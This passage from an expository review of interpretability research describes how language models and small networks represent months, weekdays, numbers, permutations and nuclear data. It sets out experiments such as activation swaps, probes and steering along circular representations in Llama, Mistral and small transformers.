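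For multi-token numbers, κ was nearly perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10 whether the optimiser was Muon or AdamW. For single-token numbers, κ stayed near chance, and the spectrum changed with the optimiser and the random initialisation. With AdamW, only one of two runs learned to add numbers it hadn't seen.

This difference arises because splitting numbers into tokens makes addition cyclic. To add 457,812 and 268,905, the model has to output the tokens 726 and 717. The second comes from 812 + 905 = 1,717, which is 717 modulo 1,000, with 1 to carry. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. Single-token sums never wrap around, so no particular modulus is built into the task. In another experiment, which changed only the tokenizer, a transformer trained on six-digit addition learned the spikes and the remainders when each token held three digits, but learned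 neither when most numbers were single tokens.

The base of the number system also affects which features models learn. Models trained on base-15 addition learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues point out that a 15-hour clock splits into independent clocks of 3 and 5 hours, and a 10-hour clock into clocks of 2 and 5 hours, but a 16-hour clock can't be split this way.

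That explanation is incomplete. The last digit in base 16 still determines whether a number is even, and the even hours form a subgroup of the 16-hour clock, so the symmetry gave reason to expect a spike at period 2. The probes may also have missed waves that were there. The networks that added modulo 113 also used arbitrary frequencies, and a probe for small remainders would probably have failed on them even though they used waves to add.

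### From readable to used

Finding in a language model the frequencies that symmetry predicts is therefore weak evidence, because raw counts of numbers contain them too. A probe that works on numbers it wasn't trained on shows that the structure is usable, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it. The filters, patches and switched-off neurons described above show this for addition in a few models.

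Fu and colleagues tried to connect the two levels to performance by fine-tuning two of their transformers on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The one trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly resampled numbers. But resampling also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text, so the separable classes may not explain the difference.

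*Beyond the Readout* (2026) found that a probe trained to read the results of additions also worked for subtractions, and vice versa, even though the planes containing the model's waves for the two operations were only weakly aligned. An intervention designed for one operation might therefore miss the relevant plane for the other.

Adjusting the wave pattern in number embeddings can improve a model's arithmetic. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe built from sine waves to read the values of number embeddings. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted those four embeddings to fit the sine-wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

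Štefánik and colleagues later shifted activations in several models towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. However, the researchers supplied the correct answer and chose the intervention strength that worked best. The result shows that later layers can use the pattern, but not that faulty waves caused the original errors.

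Kadlčík and colleagues found little sign of the usual wave pattern in the number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and their probe performed poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any of the smaller OLMo 2 models. It may build the waves in later layers or add in some other way.

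## How Llama adds months and weekdays

Language models place the months on a circle, and small networks trained on clock addition add by rotating around circles. A language model might therefore use rotation to answer "What month is six months after August?" If January is at 30 degrees and each later month is 30 degrees further round, August is at 240 degrees. Adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420 degrees. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 60 degrees, which is February.

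The symmetry of the calendar therefore gives a precise prediction of the mechanism. Researchers have tested this prediction in general-purpose language models, and at least one model uses a different mechanism.

### Finding the circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for features that need more than one direction. Sparse autoencoders tend to cover such a feature with many similar latents, so the researchers grouped latents whose directions were close together. They then rebuilt a model's activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2 small, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the weekdays and the months did too.

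They also scored each group on whether it was truly multi-dimensional. A group scored badly if its activations split into two independent quantities, or if many of them bunched along a line. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The circles scored well, but people still had to pick them out, and Michaud, a co-author, later described looking through thousands of plots. Among about 2,000 groups from Mistral, only the weekdays and months seemed clearly interesting, although the method may have missed others.

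### Moving the starting day

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 144 prompts about months, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", and 49 about weekdays. Llama 3 8B got 143 of the month prompts and 29 of the weekday prompts right, and Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 10 and 8 right, about what guessing would give, so having a circle of months is not enough for a model to add months.

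For the two larger models, they intervened at the token that names the starting day or month. They fitted a plane in which the days lay on a circle, then moved the activation from one day's position to another's, such as from Monday's to Thursday's. They replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday at that token could affect the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the token's entire activation vector. In layer 5 of Mistral, they also moved the activation to points all over the disc, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

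These experiments are good evidence that the models read the starting day from its position on the circle, but they don't show how the models then add. If a model converted Thursday to the number 4 and used ordinary addition, moving the point to Thursday would change the answer in the same way.

### Errors past December

Feucht and colleagues studied the addition step in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. It also answered 97% of sums of two numbers up to 100 correctly.

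| Task | Offsets up to one cycle | All offsets | Answer falls within the cycle | Answer goes past its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

Llama-3.1-8B does worse on questions that go past the end of the cycle, such as "four months after November", than on questions that stay within it, such as "four months after January". A model that rotated around a circle should find both equally easy, because a circle has no beginning. Part of the gap in the last two columns arises because long offsets are more likely to go past the end of the cycle. But a gap remains for offsets of 12 months or less, where the published accuracies imply that the model correctly answered all 66 questions that stay within the year and about two-thirds of the 78 that go past December.

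However, the gap may depend on the prompt's wording. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the "calendar math" prompt and found 95% accuracy when they counted only the twelve month names as possible answers. The errors past December are a reason to doubt the rotation hypothesis, but they don't disprove it.

### Where the model combines the inputs

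Feucht and colleagues next looked for where Llama combines the starting month and the offset. They used distributed alignment search, which searches for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries one piece of information. If some directions carry the starting month, copying only that part of the activations from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. The method adjusts the directions until such swaps work as often as possible, and the researchers then test them on new pairs of prompts. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and they needed eight directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary sums.

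Llama combines the starting item and the offset into an answer at the last token of the prompt, in the MLP of layer 18. Just before that MLP, the researchers could swap either the starting item or the offset on its own, with success rates of 93% to 99% on the three calendar tasks. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the answer now worked 85% of the time for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. The answers to ordinary sums emerged at the same point.

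If the model had rotated the starting month to reach the answer, the answer should have appeared on a month circle there. The researchers searched for one using the method of Engels and colleagues. They found a circle for the starting month at its own token in many layers, but couldn't reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence by itself, because they searched only the top five principal components and a circle could lie outside them.

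### Swapping sums and months

The stronger evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. Feucht and colleagues had found the directions for each task separately, so their search did not select for directions that were interchangeable between tasks.

The researchers first copied the answer from an ordinary sum into a calendar question. If the model computes calendar answers as numbers, inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce "February", the month that 14 stands for. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly, and the success rate was at least 40% on all three tasks. The model didn't output "14" in these cases, so its later layers had converted the number into a month.

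They then did the reverse, copying the answer from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. The model usually output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both, the intervention produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, and it never made the model more likely to name a month. The researchers suggest that the extra hundred appears because calendar sums are always small, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit.

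This second experiment is hard to reconcile with rotation by twelfths of a turn. Such a rotation would put two months after January and five months after October at the same point on the circle, since both are March. But the model output 3 when the researchers copied from the first kind of question and 15 when they copied from the second.

In many of its errors past December, Llama-3.1-8B adds correctly but fails to convert the sum back to a month. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its activations into an addition problem produces 30, the correct sum, which corresponds to June. Across the month questions the model got wrong, 63% of these interventions produced the correct sum.

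### Six months after August, step by step

The 28 addition neurons mentioned earlier are in the MLP of layer 18 and make up about 0.2% of its neurons. Their periods range from 2 to 100. Sixteen of them also write strongly to the directions for month answers, and 15 to those for weekday answers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, works through 6 + 8 at the three shortest periods. Adding the period of 20 shows why the model also needs longer periods.

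| | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August (8) | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Six (6) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Remainder of the sum | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Angle on that circle | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° |

Each column is a small clock-addition problem, which the neurons with that period solve together. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 have the same remainders for periods 2, 5 and 10, so those periods alone can't separate April, February and December. On the period-20 circle, 14 is opposite 4 and 24. The short periods still help separate neighboring numbers, because 13 and 14 are only 18 degrees apart on the period-20 circle but half a turn apart on the period-2 circle.

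Each neuron in Llama's MLPs can combine two inputs because it multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In one period-5 neuron, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading for the hour and one for the offset. In the other 11, both readings respond to both inputs, as they do in all 28 neurons on ordinary sums. The trigonometric identities used in clock addition also require products, but Feucht and colleagues didn't show that these neurons follow those identities exactly.

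Switching off the 28 neurons makes Llama worse at calendar questions as well as ordinary sums. The table also shows results with only those 28 neurons left on in that MLP. The calendar figures are for offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
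| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the answer on every task. But without them, the model still does much better than guessing, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

Feucht and colleagues also tried to change Llama's answers by changing the waves. Using only ordinary sums, they trained probes to read the sine and cosine of the sum at each period. They then used the probes' directions to set the waves in calendar questions to a different sum. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, this worked for months, weekdays and hours.

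However, the researchers had to amplify the waves to ten times their natural strength. Results also varied between prompts, with steering largely failing for "three months after January" but working for most targets with "seven months after January". For this reason, Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The swaps between tasks are better evidence because they used activations at their natural strength.

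### Gaps in the account

Feucht and colleagues don't claim to know how the model numbers the weekdays, and they describe this part of their evidence as messy. The swaps between weekdays and sums made sense only if Monday was 5, rather than 1 as one would expect. The wave experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. These results may be compatible, because Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and 10 falls at the same point as 0 in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, the periods used to steer weekdays.

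They also didn't study how the model turns 14 into February. This step must account for the calendar's cycle, since 2 and 14 both have to give February. The model does worse on explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?" than on the equivalent calendar questions, so it probably doesn't use a general method for taking remainders. It might have learned separately which month each small number stands for, or it might use the month circle for this step.

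The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. The same model might handle "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September?" differently.

### How far the two studies conflict

Most of the results are consistent if they describe successive steps of the computation. Engels and colleagues intervened at the token for the starting day, which worked mostly in early layers. They found that information about the starting day moves to the last token in layers 15 to 17, after which changes at the original token have little effect. Feucht and colleagues found that the addition happens at the last token in layer 18. A model could therefore identify August by its place on the month circle, convert it to 8 as the information moves to the last token, and add 6 there.

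Haim and McNamee found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing the starting month or the offset affected the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the last token towards a different answer worked in roughly the last third. The pattern also held for weekdays and clock times. These results make it less likely that the two studies disagree only because they used different models, but they don't show that Mistral or Qwen adds in base 10.

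The conflict is over how to interpret the circles, which Engels and colleagues describe as "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, that description fits how the model identifies the starting month but not how it adds. Nobody has run the swaps between calendar questions and sums on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, so those models may add by rotation.

### Steering along the circle

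The circle in the late layers affects the model's answers. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday averages. They then moved the activation from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

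Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. The output probabilities along the curve also stayed closer to those the model produces naturally. Their total deviation was 0.34 for weekdays and 0.36 for months, compared with 0.93 and 1.09 along the line.

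They also worked backwards, choosing a smooth path of output probabilities and searching for activations that produced it. The resulting paths bent much like the curve (R² of 0.77 for weekdays, against 0.42 for a straight line), which is decent evidence that the shape matters for the output. But layer 28 comes ten layers after the addition, so these experiments concern how the model outputs an answer it has already computed.

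None of this requires cyclic symmetry, since steering along a curve also beat steering along a straight line for letters and ages, which lie on open curves. The researchers had to supply the order of the days and the fact that they form a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed loop. This version still reliably steered a model to the intended answers on four arithmetic tasks.

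Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday in Mistral 7B, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions between the days on the circle represent times between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. It found similar shifts, but of at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

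They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's representation halfway along the circle to the next or previous day. The predicted time changed by about a minute. An equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore encodes the time of day elsewhere in its activations.

Gupta and colleagues also steered the model around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays, so the model behaved as if there were seven separate states. The same thing happened on the weekday questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. The smooth changes appeared only when Gupta and colleagues steered close to the output. They caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a distinct state, and that weekdays are discrete, so continuous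 concepts such as colours could behave differently.

These results don't count against the symmetry-based theory or against rotation. The weekdays have seven shifts and no half-shift, so the theory predicts seven points on a circle but nothing about the arcs between them. Rotation would also need only those seven positions.

### What the calendar's symmetry predicted

For Llama-3.1-8B, the calendar's symmetry correctly predicted that the model would represent months in a circle, both for the month in the question and, in late layers, for the answer. It also correctly predicted that the model would use waves to add. However, the predicted waves repeat every 12 months or 7 days, while the model uses periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which come from its representation of ordinary numbers. The symmetry also predicted that adding and wrapping around would happen in a single step, but the model first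 computes a sum that can exceed 12 and then converts it.

The prediction failed because Llama doesn't treat calendar arithmetic as a separate task. The small networks trained on clock addition did, since they had nothing else to learn. A language model has already learned to add numbers, and Goodfire suggests that training favours reusing existing mechanisms because a model has limited parameters. To predict the mechanism, a researcher would have needed to know what else the model could do, which can't be inferred from the calendar's symmetry.

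## Group tasks with changing symbols or long sequences

Unlike Llama-3.1-8B, a small network trained on a single group task usually learns the group's irreps. Researchers can't rely on this, even when they know the group exactly, if the symbols take on new meanings in every sequence or the network must multiply many elements instead of two.

### Symbols with no fixed meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 200 facts such as "kt=b", which means k combined with t gives b. They randomly assigned 16 letters to group elements for every sequence, so k might be the identity in one sequence and a reflection in the next. The groups were addition on clocks with 3 to 10 hours, and the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon. The model had to predict each answer from earlier facts in the sequence.

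This task has a second symmetry. Swapping letters consistently throughout a sequence gives another valid sequence, and the correct answer changes in the same way. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) defines a renaming as any one-to-one exchange of the interchangeable tokens that leaves the others unchanged (here, the equals sign and the comma). There are about 21 trillion ways to rename the 16 letters.

Suppose a table of similarities between the letters is unchanged by every renaming. A renaming can take any pair of different letters to any other pair, so all off-diagonal entries equal the same value, b. If the diagonal entries are a, the table has one eigenvalue of a + 15b, whose eigenvector has all entries equal, and 15 eigenvalues of a − b. After subtracting the average vector, every letter is equally far from every other letter, like the corners of a tetrahedron but in 15 dimensions. The letters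 can't lie on a circle, because 16 different points on a circle can't all be equally far apart.

So symmetry still predicts a representation, but one that contains no information about the group. The irrep algorithm needs an embedding that stores the matrix for k, but the correct matrix changes between sequences. This argument applies only to the fixed embeddings. A model could still form a circular representation within a sequence after working out what the letters mean, much as Llama-3.1-8B forms a grid from a random walk in its prompt.

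Renaming also limits the mechanism, because a rule that works under any renaming can only check whether letters match. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) note that permuting the alphabet doesn't change which positions hold the same token. They prove that, with enough varied examples, wide transformers can learn rules about matching symbols and apply them to symbols absent from training, while fully connected networks can't.

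Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied how training affects the weights in tasks of this kind. They proved that if an attention-only transformer's weights start as combinations of a few elementary operations, training keeps them that way. The operations include matching a token to itself and looking a fixed number of positions back. They showed by experiment, but did not prove, that weights with other starting values also become such combinations during training.

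### A four-element example

Suppose the letters m, k, t and b stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a four-hour clock. The full table of facts is then:

| | m | k | t | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **m** | m | k | t | b |
| **k** | k | t | b | m |
| **t** | t | b | m | k |
| **b** | b | m | k | t |

The model sees only some of these facts and doesn't know which number each letter stands for. Todd and colleagues found three ways in which it can answer a question it hasn't seen before:

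- **Commutative copying.** If "tk=b" has appeared, the model can copy b as the answer to "kt=". This is always right on a clock, where order doesn't matter.
- **Identity recognition.** The fact "mt=t" shows that m is the identity, so the answer to "mk=" must be k.
- **Closure-based cancellation.** Suppose the model has seen "bk=m", "kk=t", "km=k" and "tt=m". The letters that appear alongside k or t are m, k, t and b, so the answer to "kt=" should be one of these (the closure). No letter appears twice in a row or column of a group's table. "kk=t" and "km=k" therefore rule out t and k, and "tt=m" rules out m, which leaves b.

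### Testing the three mechanisms

Todd and colleagues found that copying depends mainly on one attention head in the last layer. They took this head's activations from sequences with a repeated fact and inserted them into sequences where copying was impossible. This raised the probability of the copied answer by an average of 0.91, while doing the same with any other head raised it by no more than 0.08. For reversed facts, the same head raised it by 0.48.

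The head copies reversed facts even when order matters. On questions about polygon symmetries, it promoted the right answer most strongly only 32.5% of the time, but 97% of the time it promoted the token it attended to most. It has therefore learned a rule about matching letters that happens to be correct for clock arithmetic, where order doesn't matter.

For identity questions, one head promotes both letters in the question and the copying head suppresses the identity. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated identity questions from others, and shifted the activations for other questions along it. The model then answered with one of the question's own letters 99.2% of the time. When the researchers added a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the model chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time. When the false fact made the right-hand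 letter look like the identity, the model chose the left-hand letter 79.6% of the time.

For cancellation, they searched for one part of the activations that encodes the closure and another that encodes the eliminated letters. Swapping the closure part between sequences changed the answer as predicted in over 99% of cases. Swapping the elimination part worked almost as well, but only after they excluded identity questions, which suggests that the model handles those questions separately.

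Each part needed about 16 dimensions, the number of letters, and probes for different letters mostly pointed in unrelated directions, as we would expect from renaming symmetry. The researchers slightly broke this symmetry by never letting the letter "a" stand for an identity during training, and the elimination probe for "a" was the least accurate, at 77% compared with 81–87% for the others.

### Accuracy and unseen groups

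With enough facts, the model was almost perfect even on questions where neither the fact nor its reverse had appeared. It did about as well on the three groups of order 8 that weren't in its training data. Todd and colleagues also wrote questions that each mechanism could solve and added a set that requires associativity, the rule that (xy)z = x(yz).

| What the question requires | Accuracy after 50 facts | Accuracy after 200 facts |
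|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated fact | 100% | 100% |
| Copying a reversed fact | 98% | 99% |
| Recognising the identity | 99% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 97% | 76% |
| Associativity | 60% | 40% |

The model is worst at using associativity, the property that makes the irrep algorithm possible. Cancellation doesn't need associativity, so it also works on quasigroups, whose tables have no repeats in any row or column but whose operations needn't be associative. On quasigroups, the model got at most about half of the non-copyable questions right, but up to 100% of those that cancellation could solve. So cancellation relies on a property that groups share with less symmetric structures.

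On average across different numbers of facts, identity recognition and cancellation could solve 68% of the non-copyable questions, but the model got 87% right. These two mechanisms therefore leave at least 19 percentage points unexplained, which may come from partial use of associativity or from guessing among the few remaining letters.

### Following a long series of shuffles

Even when symbols keep their meanings, the length of the sequence can change the mechanism. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sequential Group Composition* that, under certain assumptions, two-layer networks learn long products one irrep at a time. But the number of neurons they need grows exponentially with sequence length. For addition modulo 113, the paper's construction uses 336 neurons to add two numbers and 315,392 to add ten. Deeper networks can avoid this growth by combining a few elements at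 a time, though the paper doesn't prove that training finds such a solution.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to follow 100 shuffles of three or five objects and report the order after each one. Each shuffle is a permutation, so the current order is the product of all the permutations so far.

This task matters because following chess moves, running a program or keeping track of who holds which coin can all require composing permutations, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. The task's difficulty depends on the group. Some groups, called solvable, can be broken down into commutative pieces. The group of shuffles of three objects is solvable, but the group of shuffles of five is not. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer with a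 fixed number of layers can follow arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles of five objects.

Li and colleagues found evidence of two algorithms. One, the associative algorithm, relies on the fact that neighbouring shuffles can be combined in any grouping. With eight shuffles, one layer combines them into pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and a third combines the two fours. A sequence of 100 needs seven such rounds.

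The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the whole sequence. Every permutation can be made from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. A sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd permutations and even otherwise, so the model only has to count the odd ones, in any order. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. The model then identifies the correct arrangement by combining neighbouring permutations.

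In theory, a model can track shuffles of three objects with a fixed number of layers, however many shuffles there are. Li and colleagues found no sign that models use this method or work through the shuffles one at a time. The group determines which shortcuts exist, but a model may not use them.

### Telling the two algorithms apart

Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations in one layer, from the start of the sequence up to some position. If a model combines neighbours, information about the first shuffle moves towards the end in increasingly large jumps, so a longer stretch must be restored in later layers to bring back the original answer. Some models showed this pattern for every change, while others showed it only when the change preserved the parity of the answer. When the change flipped the parity, restoring part of the sequence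 in the middle layers of these models produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected if they had already computed parity separately.

Other tests divided the models in the same way:

- **Probes.** In parity-associative models, a linear probe could read the parity in early layers, well before it could read the exact order of the objects. In associative models, it could read the parity only in the last layer or not at all.
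- **Attention.** Parity-associative models had early heads that attended mainly to odd shuffles. In a model trained on three objects, one head did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the associative model exceeded about 3%.
- **Longer sequences.** As sequences got longer, parity-associative models lost the exact order before they lost the parity. Associative models lost both at the same length, and usually coped with longer sequences.

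Li and colleagues caution that each algorithm requires these patterns, but finding them doesn't prove that a model uses the algorithm. They also leave open whether models track ordinary descriptions in the same way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) offers some evidence that they do, since its probes suggest that Llama-3.1-70B processes the changes in a text in parallel.

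### Deriving parity in advance

We can tell that parity might be useful without inspecting a network. Swapping two elements changes their product from yx to xy, which differs by the factor xyx⁻¹y⁻¹. If we put all elements that differ by products of such factors into the same class, then the class of a product depends only on which elements are multiplied, not on their order. For permutations, the two classes are the even and odd permutations.

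Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, proved that for sequences of three or more elements, this class is all that can always be recovered without using the elements' order. From this they predicted that a model that can identify the class but can't distinguish between its f members should be exactly right 1/f of the time.

After training, small transformers could follow short sequences exactly but lost track of longer ones. The table shows how often the models' answers at positions 17 to 100 were exactly right, counting only answers in the right class.

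| Group | Class size | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles of three objects | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Even shuffles of four objects | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| SL(2,3), a group of 24 matrices | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Shuffles of four objects | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| Shuffles of five objects | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The models usually identified the class over 99% of the time, so these figures don't reflect a general failure to learn. The even shuffles of five objects all belong to one class, so a model that ignores order has nothing to learn from them, and the models did no better than chance. Group theory predicted these results unusually precisely, with no parameter fitted to them. But some transformers trained with a different set-up tracked finer classes that do depend on order, so the prediction doesn't cover every model.

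In Marchetti and colleagues' theory, networks tend to learn small irreps before large ones, and longer sequences strengthen this preference. Parity might therefore come first because it corresponds to the one-dimensional sign irrep. For sequences of two five-object shuffles in the simplest encoding, the quantity that determines the order of learning is twice as large for the sign irrep as for a four-dimensional irrep. For sequences of ten, it is 512 times as large. The small difference at two shuffles may explain why the preference was hard to see in networks that combined only two elements. However, the theory covers two-layer networks, not transformers.

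### Merging and updating

Recurrent networks can use partial information that doesn't help a model that merges stretches of a sequence. For example, a recurrent network could track only objects 1 and 2 among five, easily updating their places after each shuffle. But suppose a merging model summarizes the first 50 shuffles and the next 50 separately, recording only where each stretch moves the objects that start in places 1 and 2. If the first 50 shuffles move objects 1 and 2 to places 4 and 5, the second summary doesn't show where those objects go next, so the two summaries can't be merged.

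Zhang and Li proved that a summary that can be merged in this way must correspond to a special kind of subgroup, called a normal subgroup. If the summary only has to be updated one step at a time, any subgroup is enough. In their main survey, transformers tracked only normal subgroups, while recurrent networks also tracked non-normal ones for part of training. With even shuffles of five objects, all six recurrent networks tracked just two of the objects at one stage. This left three possible orders, and accuracy was about one third.

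The irreps reappear in these networks. Two objects can occupy 20 pairs of places. In four of the six networks, the average activations for these pairs formed the corners of a dodecahedron, the shape that the group's three-dimensional irreps would produce. The researchers then copied only this part of the activations (or a seven-dimensional part in the other two networks) from one sequence to another. Over the next 50 shuffles, 90–99.9% of the predictions followed the two objects from the first sequence.

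### Reflections of a triangular tiling

Grigsby and colleagues studied an infinite group, so they couldn't list every element as researchers do for clock addition. It is a Coxeter group, which means it is generated by reflections. Its elements are symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles, and three reflections, a₁, a₂ and a₃, generate them all. Each symmetry can be written as a word in these letters, often in several ways. For example, a₁a₂a₁ and a₂a₁a₂ are the same symmetry.

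The researchers trained a transformer with one attention layer to predict which letters can come first or last in a shortest word for a given symmetry. When predicting last letters, the model attended mainly to every other position, counting back from the end. This pattern led them to a rule, which they then proved. The final letter of a shortest word always counts as a possible last letter. The second-to-last letter counts only if some letter matches the one two places later and its position has the same parity as the word's length. In a₁a₂a₁a₃a₂, for instance, the first and third letters match, so the same symmetry must also have a shortest word ending in a₃, such as a₂a₁a₃a₂a₃.

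When predicting first letters, the model attended mainly to the start of the word. The researchers then proved that the first six letters are enough if the word is the alphabetically first of the shortest words for its symmetry. The model still did well when they hid all but the first five letters. They suspect experts already know both results, but they couldn't find either in the literature.

Here researchers used the network to help find a mathematical rule, whereas the other studies used mathematics to predict what networks learn. Attention patterns suggested the rule but don't show that the model uses it, and Grigsby and colleagues didn't extract the model's algorithm. How accuracy changed with word length depended heavily on the training data. Accuracy began to fall at length 5 for models trained on random words and at length 8 for those trained on words without immediate repeats. It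 stayed near 100% up to length 36 for those trained on the alphabetically first shortest words.

The rule for last letters depends only on whether letters match, so renaming the three reflections in any way doesn't change it. The tiling has this symmetry too, since all three reflections play the same role. The alphabetical training data lack it because they include a₁a₂a₁ but not a₂a₁a₂.

### Which symmetry to use

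A researcher predicting a mechanism should first ask whether the symbols keep their meanings. If they don't, renaming symmetry matters more than the group, because it rules out the fixed embeddings that the irrep algorithm needs. It favours matching and copying instead. If the symbols are fixed and the network combines only two of them, the irrep algorithm is the natural guess. For long sequences, the more useful question is which partial information the network can merge or update, and the researcher can use group theory to list the options.

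None of these symmetries determines which algorithm a network will learn. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Pythia models on shuffles of three objects, the models tended to learn the associative algorithm. When they first trained the models to predict parity, the models consistently learned the parity-associative algorithm, even though the group and the final task were the same.

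## A model of atomic nuclei, and patterns that need no symmetry

Researchers who train a network on permutations know the group before they start. Atomic nuclei are a harder case because their regularities are only approximate.

A nucleus has Z protons and N neutrons, or A = Z + N particles in total. Its binding energy is the energy it would take to pull them all apart. The "liquid drop" formula, which is almost a century old, treats the nucleus as a drop of dense fluid:

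E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + a₅δ/√A

The first term, the volume term, is the largest. The next two account for weaker binding at the surface and for the repulsion between protons. The asymmetry term, a₄(N − Z)²/A, lowers the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. In the pairing term, δ is 1 if Z and N are both even, −1 if both are odd, and 0 otherwise.

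### Learning from nuclear data

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict up to ten properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, radius and the energy needed to remove one neutron. The data covered 3,363 nuclei and included some estimated values. Largely the same team had already built a model of this kind, *NuCLR*.

The network is a small two-layer transformer. It receives three tokens, for the proton number, the neutron number and the property to predict, and each token has its own learned vector. The researchers fixed the attention so that every token attends equally to all the others. The input doesn't encode that 50 comes before 51, so any order among the vectors has to come from training.

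In the first three principal components, the vectors for the proton numbers lay in order along a helix, and so did those for the neutron numbers. The vectors for even and odd proton numbers also separated along one component. The helix appeared only when the network had to predict binding energy, while the even–odd split was clearest when it had to predict the energies needed to remove particles.

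Networks that did better on unseen nuclei tended to have more orderly vectors and a clearer even–odd split. But the researchers varied performance by changing the share of the data used for training, so more data could have caused both the better performance and the clearer structure.

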